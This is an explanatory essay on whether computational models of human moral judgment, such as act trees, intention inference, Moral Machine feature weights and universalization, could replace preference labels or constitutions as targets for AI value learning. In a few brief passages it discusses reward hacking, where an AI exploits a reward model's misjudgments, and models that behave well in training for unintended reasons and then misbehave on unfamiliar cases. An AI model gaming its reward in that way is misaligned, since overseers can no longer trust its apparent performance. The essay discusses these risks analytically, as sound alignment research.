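# Could computational models of human moral judgment serve as value-learning targets?

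## What is being proposed, and what would it replace?

Value learning means giving an AI its goals by inferring them from human data instead of writing them by hand. Usually, people mark which of two chatbot answers is better, or whether a described act is acceptable, and engineers train the AI to behave in the ways people marked well. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how people get from a description of a situation (who was hurt, who meant what, which rule was at stake) to a judgment about whether an act was wrong. The proposal is to put such a model between the human data and the AI, which would then learn its values through an explicit account of moral judgment instead of from people's verdicts alone.

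In 2022, Awad, Levine and colleagues put the idea in a general form in *Computational ethics*. They followed the vision scientist David Marr, who tried to describe seeing as the conversion of one kind of information into another, precisely enough for an engineer to program it into a machine. They want the same for ethics. Most theories of moral judgment are of little use to an engineer because, as they point out, the theories exist only in words and make only loose predictions, such as that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others.

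### From labels to a reward

A preference label records a person's judgment of which of two options is better, or of whether an act is acceptable, and engineers use it directly as training data. People can't label everything an AI produces in training, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, on the labels they have. The reward model gives any output a score, and further training pushes the AI towards outputs with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A training process's target is whatever it pushes the AI's behaviour to match, which in RLHF is the reward model's score.

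The standard bridge from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the friend's partner is unfaithful, and the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The labeller does prefer A. Fitting now shifts the scores to make that choice more probable, in proportion to how far the prediction fell short of certainty, which is 0.27. With a step size of 1, A rises to 1.77, B drops to 0.23, and the predicted chance becomes 0.82. Had the labeller chosen B, the shortfall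 would have been 0.73, the scores would have moved to 0.77 and 1.23, and the model would now favour B. (In practice the scores come out of a neural network, so each label changes the network's weights and thereby the scores of many other answers too.)

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore can't set a score below which an answer is unacceptable, and A may be preferred only because B is worse. Pooling labels from many people also makes disagreement between them indistinguishable from inconsistency in one person. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer A, the fitted difference is about 1, the same as if a single labeller picked A 73 times in 100. The scores also don't record why anyone chose as they did.

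### What the leading laboratories do now

Google and Anthropic still use human labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the phase that turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant, and a later summary of Gemini's training data gives the same list (Google, 2026). Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection".

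Developers now also rely heavily on written documents, though. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long text setting out the values it wants them to have. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original method, Constitutional AI. The model drafts answers, criticises and revises them against the constitution, and trains on the revisions. It then produces new answers, an AI evaluates those against the constitution, and the evaluations are used to train a reward model. The method therefore still uses a reward model, but an AI applying a written text does work that human labellers used to do. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. The earlier constitution was a list of separate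 principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic thinks a model needs those reasons to exercise judgment in novel situations.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Deliberative alignment is one technique for training a model to follow such a document. The model learns to reason in writing about the relevant policies before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this reasoning lets its models follow the specific guidelines and policies the company has set. Google (2026) also reports using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to align its models with written content safety policies.

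In all these recipes, people contribute either labels, which each settle one case, or prose, which covers many. With prose, the trained model must work out how to weigh the principles against each other in cases the writers did not foresee, and developers have only partial control over how it does that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution.

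A cognitive model would use equations to represent how people weigh moral considerations. Its advocates have to say what it adds to raw labels, which start from the same human verdicts. Because current practice no longer relies on labels alone, they also have to say what it adds to an AI that can already read an explanation of human values and reason about it.

### What makes a model cognitive

A cognitive model of moral judgment is an explicit mathematical account of the steps by which a person gets from a situation to a judgment. It takes in features (described properties of a case, such as the number of people harmed) and outputs a verdict, which can be whether an act is acceptable, a choice between two options, or a rating. Modellers choose the operations in between because psychologists have some reason to think people do something similar. They usually leave a few numbers free and fit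 them to data.

A flexible neural network can take the same features and fit the same verdicts with no such commitments. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, illustrate the difference with choices about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. In their model, the decision-maker first "edits" each feature, for example by ignoring or rescaling it. A fixed rule then combines the edited features into a choice. The rule could be Bradley–Terry or a count of how many features favour each patient. Interviews had shown that some people edit heavily, treating the number of dependents only as "none" or "some".

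A researcher could fit three models to the choices of a person who does this. A linear model adds up weighted features, so it has to give every extra dependent the same value and cannot represent the threshold. A neural network can reproduce the threshold given enough choices, but only as part of what Cousins and colleagues call a "hopelessly opaque process". In the two-stage model, the threshold is a separate component that anyone can look at.

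Now suppose every patient in the data had at most three dependents, and the next one has eight. This case is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the cases the model was fitted to, as another patient with two dependents would not. The linear model extends its straight line and gives the patient a large bonus. The network's output depends on details of its fitting that nobody chose. The two-stage model treats eight like three. That is correct if the person thinks in terms of "none" and "some", but wrong if they were indifferent between one and three and would be moved by eight. The cognitive model extrapolates only as well as its assumption about the person holds, and the original choices may not be enough to show whether it does.

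This is why it matters what kind of description a model offers. It can describe what a mind computes, meaning which verdict it reaches in each situation, or the steps by which it reaches that verdict. Marr called these the computational and algorithmic levels, with the physical machinery as a third. For example, a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can multiply the same two numbers and get the same answer by different steps.

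Two people can reach the same moral verdicts by different procedures. Suppose neither ever opens a colleague's private files, one because a rule forbids it and the other because they consider each time what the colleague would agree to. Their verdicts match until the colleague is out of reach and would obviously want a file opened. Then only the second would open it. If two procedures agreed on every possible case, the choice between them would affect only speed, typical mistakes and the explanations one could give. But no data set contains every possible case, so a hypothesis about the procedure people follow is also a prediction about the missing cases, and it can be false even if it fits all the verdicts collected.

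### Four jobs for such a model

"Using a cognitive model to align an AI" could mean at least four things.

- As the reward itself, the model scores the AI's outputs during training, taking the place of the reward model.
- As a constraint, it restricts what a reward model can learn from labels to patterns that a human judge might plausibly follow.
- As a reasoning procedure, it supplies steps that the AI learns to go through before it answers or acts.
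- As a check, it stays out of training altogether, and testers compare its predictions with the verdicts of the finished AI.

Cousins and colleagues work on the constraint. They derive the class of models that fitting may search from a handful of axioms about how comparisons should behave. For instance, swapping the order of the two patients should not change who gets the kidney. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to learn a repertoire of reasoning procedures that approximate fair agreement with different amounts of effort. The check resembles the "evaluate" stage in *Computational ethics*, where Awad and colleagues propose that researchers test whether a machine's decisions match human ones and whether they are the decisions it should make.

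The jobs differ greatly in how good the model has to be. Training against a reward favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the model misjudges them. This is usually called reward hacking, and Cousins and colleagues list it among the dangers of fitting human choices with an unsuitable class of models. A cognitive model used as the reward would therefore have to be accurate even on strange outputs that no person has ever judged. A model used as a check can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because investigating a false alarm only takes time.

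### The claims to be tested

Supporters expect a cognitive model to need less data. For example, ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 kinds of case. A model that scores each kind separately has 1,024 scores to estimate, while one that gives each feature a fixed positive or negative weight has only ten weights to estimate. But an ordinary weighted sum achieves the same reduction without any theory of the mind, so the reduction alone doesn't justify using psychology. A useful test would be whether psychological assumptions reduce the data needed while losing less accuracy than cruder assumptions do.

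The more ambitious hope is that these models would extrapolate better to new cases. *Computational ethics*, by Awad and colleagues, argues that matching patterns of human judgment will not be enough when no closely similar judgments exist to copy, such as when a new disease forces hospitals to ration beds and ventilators. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a queue. A customer who has already been served drops a spoon and walks to the front of the line for another, and most readers will think that is probably fine. A hand-written rule against cutting in line is too general to allow it, and a system trained on examples goes wrong when a legitimate exception looks nothing like them. The paper argues that people handle such cases by working out afresh what the rule is for, and a model of how they do that might handle them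 too.

The third attraction is that people can inspect the parts. Someone who sees that a kidney-allocation model ignores the difference between one dependent and four can object. Cousins and colleagues cite an interview study in which one participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank patients by the wrong priorities. Accurate predictions do little to address that worry if nobody can see how the system makes them.

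However, if a model's structure rests on a wrong assumption, more labels cannot correct the error. Classical theories of choice assumed strict consistency (for example, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), and decades of experiments found that people systematically violate it. Cousins and colleagues respond with weaker axioms, but they acknowledge choosing these to describe good decision-making as well as actual decision-making, so their model is partly prescriptive.

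The domains are also narrow. The queue study used 25 short stories set in a deli, an airport and a bathroom line, and the kidney models compare patients described by a fixed set of features. A chatbot, by contrast, gets free text from strangers. Before any of these models can run, a person or another system has to turn that text into features, for example by deciding whether a remark counts as a threat or whether a person counts as affected. Much of the moral difficulty may lie in that step, which the models don't perform.

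People make moral mistakes, and a faithful model of their judgment reproduces them. Awad and colleagues describe the queue study as a contribution to descriptive ethics, which studies what people think is right rather than what is right. Preference labels also reflect people's moral mistakes, and some critics reject preferences as a target altogether. In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues suggest formalising human moral decision-making first and then modifying it to meet better standards. This plan requires finding the part of the model that produces the mistake.

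## How do models that weigh outcomes and intentions reach a verdict?

A runaway train is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by throwing a man off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, so a model that only counts deaths has to give both the same verdict. But Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, reports an experiment with 40 participants whose verdicts on the two cases differed sharply. One person found it "amazing that I would not throw a person but would throw a switch".

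The verdict must depend on something besides the number of deaths. In most models of these cases, that factor is the agent's intention, meaning whether the harm was part of the plan or a by-product of it. The models differ on how people infer the intention and how much it affects the verdict.

### Parsing the act

Mikhail, a legal scholar, borrows an explanation from linguistics. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Linguists explain this by supposing that the mind gives the sentence a structure and applies rules to that structure. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) proposed that moral judgment works the same way. The 125 participants in its three experiments largely agreed about which acts were permissible. But the principles they offered as justification varied widely, and they consistently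 failed to state the principles that, according to the theory, their verdicts rested on.

The structure in question is an act tree. A single movement of the arm can be throwing a switch, turning a train and killing a man, and the tree arranges these descriptions by time and by role. Its trunk runs from the first movement, through the means, to the end that the agent is pursuing. Anything that branches off the trunk is a side effect. Mikhail's trees for the two cases come out like this:

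| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throw the switch, turn the train | Take hold of the man, throw him, make the train hit him |
| End | The train doesn't kill the five | The train doesn't kill the five |
| Side effects | The train hits the man; he dies | He dies |
| Batteries among the means | None | Three |

Even in the footbridge case, the man's death is a side effect, because his body stops the train and the rescue would work just as well if he survived. The difference between the cases is the battery. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) takes this concept from tort law and breaks it into three elements: a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and harmful contact as the result. He treats consent and privileges such as self-defence separately, as defences. For instance, a surgeon's incision may have all three elements, but the patient's consent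 makes it acceptable.

Two rules then produce the verdict. One prohibits harm that the agent causes on purpose, and the other permits harm that the agent merely foresees, provided that the act prevents something worse. Together they come close to the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes this as the principle that it may be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of bringing about a good result, but not as a means to that result. In the switch case, the battery is a side effect and five lives outweigh one, so the act is permissible. In the footbridge case, the battery is among the means, so the act is prohibited without weighing the five lives against the one.

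A rival explanation is that people's emotional aversion to pushing someone produces the verdict. It draws on a 2001 brain-imaging study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, who found more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge. Mikhail found that 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas describe purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both. The study therefore compared violent crimes with a mixture of "impersonal" dilemmas that includes theft, tax evasion, insider trading and environmental risk. The emotion could be a response to a classification that the mind had already made. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it doesn't establish that people have a mental definition of battery.

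The parsing also has a gap. Throwing the switch saves five people and kills one, but these physical facts don't determine which effect is the goal and which is the by-product. Mikhail suggested that people presume innocence, so if an act has a good and a bad effect, they assume that the agent intended the good one. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) tested this on the switch case. Some participants read nothing about the agent's intention, others read that he meant to save the five, and the rest read that he meant to kill the one.

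| What participants read about the intention | Said he acted to save the five | Called the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (60 people) | 98% | 72% |
| He meant to save the five (54 people) | 98% | 78% |
| He meant to kill the one (55 people) | 33% | 49% |

People who read nothing about the intention answered almost the same way as those who read that it was good. The bottom row fits the theory less well. About half of people accepted a killing that the agent wanted, when hardly anyone should have if purposeful harm is off limits. Some of them evidently didn't believe what the story said about the agent, which may explain part of this result. But intention seems to shift the verdict by degrees, which the two rules cannot represent.

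### Intention as part of a plan

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model that does. It starts from a diagram of the decision, with nodes for what the agent can choose, what happens as a result, and how much the agent values each result. Arrows show what depends on what. The model assumes that the agent follows the policy $\sigma^*$ with the highest expected value:

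$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \sigma)\, U(\zeta)$$

Here $\zeta$ is a possible outcome, $P$ is its probability under a policy and $U$ is its value to the agent. Suppose each life counts for 1 and acting has a tiny negative value. In the switch case, throwing the switch adds 5 for the people who live and subtracts 1 for the man who dies, so the agent throws it.

An outcome counts as intended if deleting it from the diagram changes the agent's best policy. (Strictly, the test identifies the smallest set of outcomes whose deletion changes the policy.) If the man on the side track is deleted, the agent still throws the switch, so his death was a side effect. If the five people are deleted, the agent no longer has a reason to accept even the tiny penalty for throwing the switch, so the agent intended to save them.

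In the loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the train will still reach the five unless it hits a man standing on the loop and stops. By this test, the agent intended to hit the man but not to kill him, because the plan would fail without the collision but would still work if he survived it. Mikhail's footbridge tree makes the same distinction. Earlier experiments had found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case than in the ordinary one, although the numbers of dead and saved are the same, and the model reproduces that order.

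It may seem evasive to say that someone who steers a train into a man doesn't intend his death. If the means are described narrowly enough, hardly any killer intends a death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the criticisms of double effect. Both models largely avoid the problem because they count the harmful contact itself as an intended harm.

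Intentions can also include later actions. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch further along would send the train onto an empty line. Throwing the first switch sends the train toward the five people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect observers to find this acceptable because the person plans to throw the second switch too. Their model therefore counts the lives at the end of the whole plan, not after the first step.

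So far the observer knows what the agent values. Usually observers have to guess, and the model treats the guess as a problem in probability:

$$P(I,D,N \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I \mid D,N)\,P(D,N)}{P(A)}$$

$A$ is the action, $I$ the intention, $D$ the agent's desires, and $N$ the norm that the agent follows, which is either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count for more. A computer draws imaginary agents at random, works out what each would do, and discards those whose action doesn't match the observed one. The probability of each intention is then estimated from its share among the remaining agents. In the version that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, for each track, there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent wants the people on it dead. An agent who follows the loved-ones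 norm values a brother as much as 30 strangers.

Permissibility then combines the inferred intention with the number of lives:

$$\text{per} = w\, f\big(1-P(\text{intended harm}\mid A)\big) + (1-w)\, g(\Delta_{\text{lives}})$$

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(x-0.7)}} \qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3x}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{lives}}$ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and $w$ is 0.8. If an observer of the switch case thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent meant harm (an invented figure), the intention term $f(0.9)$ is 0.80, the lives term $g(4)$ is 0.77, and the predicted chance that someone calls the act permissible is 0.80. If the observer becomes certain that the agent meant harm, the intention term drops to 0.007 and the prediction drops to 0.16.

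Because the formula adds the two terms, the lives term can never contribute more than 0.2. An agent who saved a million people by an obviously intended harm would score at most 0.21. People's judgments may level off like that, but the experiment didn't test it, because no scenario put more than five people on a track. The formula also gives the loop and the footbridge the same score, since the agent intends the collision in both and the same numbers of lives are at stake. It would need something extra, such as the additional batteries in Mikhail's tree, to rate throwing a man off a bridge as worse than diverting a train into him.

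Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model with 100 participants recruited online. They used 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. For each version, participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether the agent did it in order to kill or in order to save, and which norm the agent probably believed in. Participants were less accepting when the agent killed his brother than when he killed a stranger. They were also less accepting of saving the brother when more strangers died as a result.

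In all 11 combinations, participants more readily inferred an intention to save than an intention to kill, even when the agent sacrificed five people to save one. This supports the idea that participants presume innocence. The standard case is weaker evidence because a would-be murderer could have killed more people by letting the train run over the five, so participants might have inferred good intentions from the numbers alone.

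The model's predictions correlated with the average responses at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable numbers instead of five still reached 0.95. These high correlations are limited evidence for the model because averaging removes the disagreement between people, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the adjustable numbers to fit the same set-ups. They report no test on set-ups left out of the fitting. They used the loop and the double switch only to check the direction of the effect.

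### Learning whose welfare counts

The brother cases depend on a number for how much more a brother counts than a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose an account of how a child could learn such numbers by watching other people. They write a person's utility as a mixture of that person's own welfare and everyone else's:

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j$$

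$R_j$ is the welfare of person $j$, $\gamma_i$ is how far person $i$ cares about others at all, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much weight $i$ gives to $j$ in particular. In a society of 20 people there are 380 of these particular weights, and a newcomer brings more. So the model derives them from a few general principles:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

Each $f^p$ is 1 if a certain relationship holds between the two people and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^p$ is how much importance $i$ attaches to it. The six relationships are being the same person, being kin, belonging to the same group, both being people, returning each other's favours, and belonging to the same wider circle of cooperators. The remaining term, $\phi_{ij}$, is personal attachment that the principles don't explain. A learner who sees that someone puts family first can predict how that person will treat a cousin the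 learner has never met.

The model infers from people's choices how much weight they give to considerations such as kinship. If a woman gives up a day's pay to help her sister but won't do it for a stranger, it becomes more probable that she gives kinship a high weight. One choice is weak evidence, so the model pools evidence across people by assuming that the weights of individuals in a group vary around a group average. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the individual weights and the average together, so each estimate informs the other. If several members of a group put family first, the model predicts that the next member probably will too, before it has any data on that person.

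In simulations, learners watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by their own relatives and group. They soon estimated those people's weights well but stayed unsure about outsiders. The data were sparse in the sense that no two decisions had the same amounts of welfare at stake, although 2,000 observations is still a fair number for a 20-person society.

Knowing what other people value is different from sharing it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two processes by which learners settle their own weights. In external alignment, a learner $L$ moves towards the weights of the people $L$ cares about, by maximising

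$$-\sum_i \alpha_{Li} \sum_p (w_L^p - w_i^p)^2$$

A child may begin by caring only about a parent. If the parent values their group, the child comes to value its members too and then drifts towards their weights as well. Internal alignment instead reconciles the learner's principles with the learner's own feelings, by maximising

$$-\sum_i \Big(\alpha_{Li} - \sum_p w_L^p f^p(L,i)\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha_{Li}$ comes from the old weights plus any attachments. Someone with narrow loyalties who falls in love with an outsider can shrink the mismatch by giving more weight to people in general. One of the paper's examples is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with the runaway slave Jim doesn't fit the values of the society that raised him.

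These processes can change a whole society's values when simulated over generations. When a quarter of a population with narrow values formed an attachment to a random other person in each generation, broad values were dominant after three generations. The same change took about ten generations when people formed attachments mainly to those they already mixed with. Without internal alignment, almost nothing changed. Hatred, unlike attachment, narrowed an individual learner's values.

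These simulations of invented people show that the learning problem can be solved if the assumptions hold, but not whether children solve it this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues nevertheless suggest building machines that acquire values the same way. For that purpose, the theory's two halves, inference and alignment, need to be considered separately. Inferring weights from behaviour estimates the values people already hold, which is the usual aim of value learning. Internal alignment can produce values that nobody in the data held, so an AI that used it might move away from its target, for better or worse. External alignment leaves engineers to choose whom the AI starts out caring about, and much of what it comes to value depends on that choice.

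The simulations don't include intentions. An appendix shows how to add them by subtracting a penalty from the utility of any act that breaks a rule, such as a ban on intended harm. A large enough benefit could then outweigh the penalty, whereas the moral grammar's prohibition is absolute.

### Fitting the Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea of individuals nested in groups to real people's judgments. The data come from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. The victims include 20 kinds of character, which vary in age, sex, social status, fitness and species. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians may be crossing on green or on red. Each session has 13 dilemmas.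 By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from about 3 million people.

The model converts each outcome into a list of the survivors' features. An old man, for example, counts once under "old" and once under "male". A table of ones and zeros reduces 24 raw entries describing the characters and their circumstances to 18 features. Each respondent has a weight $w$ for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. The Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, then turns the value of swerving minus the value of staying into a probability of swerving.

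In this example, a car will hit two old men crossing on red if it stays on course and will kill its passenger, a girl, if it swerves. The weights are invented, and the example uses only five features to keep the sum short.

| Feature | Invented weight | Survivors with it if the car swerves | Survivors with it if the car stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Old | −0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Young | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
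| Crossing on red | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Value of the outcome** | | **0.2** | **1.8** |

The difference is −1.6, so this respondent has a 17 per cent chance of choosing to swerve. Another respondent might give the traffic light no weight and youth a weight of only 0.2. The values then become 1.0 and 1.1, and the chance rises to 48 per cent.

Unlike a reward model, the model uses a weighted sum of features instead of a neural network's score, and it gives each person their own weights. A handful of answers isn't enough to estimate one person's 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues assume that individual weights vary around a group average and that some weights tend to go together. For instance, people who strongly favour saving babies probably favour saving pregnant women too, so evidence about one preference is also evidence about the other.

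Another invented example shows how grouping affects the estimate. Suppose the group's weights for crossing on red average −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while one person's answers alone suggest +0.4, with a standard error of 0.6. If both uncertainties are roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate is an average of the two figures, each weighted by one over its squared uncertainty. That gives −0.24, much nearer to the group than to the person's own answers. With four times as many answers, the standard error would halve and the estimate would move to 0. Pulling the estimate toward the group makes sense if the person's few answers were a fluke. But if the person holds an unusual view, the model will make them look more conventional than they are until they have answered many more questions.

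For the test, Kim and colleagues picked 10,000 respondents at random and kept each one's first 13 judgments. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to the first eight judgments of each person, and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one shared set of weights for everybody, on the raw characters;
- one shared set of weights for everybody, on the abstract features;
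- separate weights for each person on the abstract features, with no group to connect them.

All the models improve as the sample grows except the third, which doesn't use other people's answers to predict a person's judgments. Kim and colleagues say the hierarchical model does better than the model of unconnected individuals because it draws on information about the group, and better than the model with shared feature weights because it allows individual differences. They plot the accuracies as curves without printing the figures, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state.

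The test supports pooling but provides little evidence about psychology. Each sample was a random collection of website visitors whom the model treated as one group, so the benefit doesn't depend on their sharing a culture. Statisticians use the same technique to estimate, for example, exam results in small schools. None of the three rival models was a flexible neural network; Agrawal and colleagues later made that comparison on Moral Machine data. Some critics also doubt that the website's dilemmas measure moral judgment well.

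Kim and colleagues looked for one sign that the model resembles how people make these judgments. In experiments on decision-making, people generally take longer when the evidence for the two options is close. If the model's weights are right, respondents should therefore be slowest when the predicted chance of swerving is near 50 per cent. Respondents were slowest there in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, excluding any that took over two minutes. This is encouraging, but any model that separates hard dilemmas from easy ones would probably show the same pattern, whatever steps it used.

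This model leaves out intention. That omission doesn't matter on the Moral Machine, where nobody's death is ever the means of saving somebody else, but a model fitted to these data would have no basis for judging the footbridge case, where one person's death is the means of saving others.

### Paying to avoid hurting people

Economists measure how much people value something by what they will give up for it, and the same approach works for harm. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which participants choose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks go either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. For the more harmful option, with $\Delta m$ extra money and $\Delta s$ extra shocks,

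$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s \qquad P(\text{choose harm}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta V}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the person's harm aversion and $\beta$ is how consistently they choose the option with the higher value. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0.7 is indifferent when each extra shock brings 2.33 units of money, and someone with a $\kappa$ of 0.3 when it brings 0.43. Across several studies, participants on average had a higher $\kappa$ for strangers than for themselves. They wanted more money to hurt someone else than to take the same shocks themselves, which is not what standard theories of selfishness or empathy predict.

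These models cover people's own choices as well as their verdicts on others. When participants went on to judge other people's choices, they assigned more blame for more pain and less blame for more profit. Those who were more averse to hurting others in their own choices also gave more weight to the harm when judging. But a person's choices and verdicts can differ, and Yu and colleagues propose measuring hypocrisy as the gap between the point at which a person will take the money and the point at which they stop blaming others for taking it. Engineers who want to use such a model as a target would have to decide which of the two points to use.

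People also use something like this formula to predict one another. In another task, participants watched an agent make these choices, guessed the next one and found out whether they were right. A model in which participants keep a running estimate of the agent's $\kappa$, and adjust it more when they are less sure of it, captured 87 per cent of the variance in predictions in the laboratory and 76 per cent online. Participants were less certain about agents who behaved badly and revised their opinions of them more readily. This asymmetry did not appear when the task was to predict how many points people would score at basketball.

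Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward and punishment, suggests a different explanation of the footbridge case. Levine and colleagues summarise two versions from 2013, by Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman. In both, one system works out an act's likely results, while another attaches a value directly to kinds of action. Pushing people usually ends badly, so it carries a bad value even in the rare case where it would save lives. Throwing switches has no such history. If a lever opened a trapdoor under the man instead, the battery would still be a means, so Mikhail's rules would still forbid it, but people haven't learned to dread pulling levers. This case doesn't fully separate the reinforcement learning explanation from Mikhail's, because the second system can also attach values to subgoals, such as dropping a man in front of a train.

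These accounts also depend on knowing what the agent was trying to do. Levine and colleagues point out that Cushman's account has to assume that the agent is acting "out of concern for others rather than malice".

### What someone has to supply by hand

All of these models depend on someone first interpreting much of the situation. Mikhail's rules need a finished act tree. The 2015 model of intention needs a complete diagram, a value for each life and a list of the norms an agent might hold. The model of moral learning needs the six relationships and information about who is kin to whom. Kim and colleagues supply the table that turns characters into features, and they leave learning it from data to future work. The harm-aversion experiments avoid most of this interpretation because money and shocks are already numerical, but few moral problems come in that form.

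Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Moral dynamics* that research in moral psychology has traditionally relied on short stories that tell people explicitly what someone did and thought. These stories also determine which considerations can come up, which makes it easy to overlook the ones they leave out. Kupfer (2026) notes in *Mental states* that moral evaluation also depends on the mind of the person affected, including whether they consented, how much they can suffer and whether they seem to deserve what happens to them. In the standard trolley problem, for example, people aren't told whether the man on the side track consents to being killed.

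Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she reported her brother's drinking to his employer, hoping that he would lose his job and finally accept treatment. The deletion test easily shows that she intended the dismissal, because her plan fails without it. But before the test can produce a verdict, someone has to decide whether the dismissal is a harm or the first step of a rescue, and whether his coworkers belong in the diagram. People who disagree about what she did might well be disagreeing about these choices.

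## How do models of rules and agreement reach a verdict?

Many people think it is wrong to skip voting or to pick flowers in a public park. A model based on outcomes and intentions can hardly explain these judgments, because one missing vote almost never changes an election, one missing flower doesn't spoil anyone's walk, and the people who do these things rarely mean any harm. When asked what is wrong with such acts, people often reply, "What if everybody did that?"

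### What if everyone felt free to do it?

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) models how people use the question "What if everyone did that?" to judge an act. In the model, people imagine that everyone *feels free* to do the act, and count only those who would want to, a process called universalization. Dentistry passes because everyone already feels free to become a dentist and few people do. Taking the question literally would rule out dentistry, which nobody thinks is wrong, because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist.

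The idea makes its most distinctive predictions when a few people can do something harmlessly but many people can't. In the main experiment, 20 holidaymakers fish in the same lake, and a new kind of hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, the fish are unaffected. If more than seven do, the fish population collapses by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has spoken to all the others and knows that none of them will. The predicted chance that someone finds this acceptable is

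$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and $U(n)$ is how well things go for everyone when $n$ people use it. The difference $U(0)-U(n_i)$ is what the group would lose if all $n_i$ people used it. $\tau$ sets how much that loss affects the verdict, and $\beta$ sets which way people lean when there is no loss.

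Suppose, with invented values, that $U$ is 0 for up to three hooks, falls linearly to −1 at seven and stays there, and that $\tau$ is 4 and $\beta$ is −2. The table compares universalization with two models that count only the change made by John's own hook. One assumes, as the story states, that nobody else will use the hook. The other assumes that everyone who is interested will use it.

| Others who would like to use the hook | Universalization | John's effect if nobody else acts | John's effect if all of them act |
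|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 19 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The pessimist objects only in the middle row, where one more hook could make a difference. With 19 hooks in the water, the fish will die out whether or not another is added. Only universalization predicts that people will object most when interest is highest.

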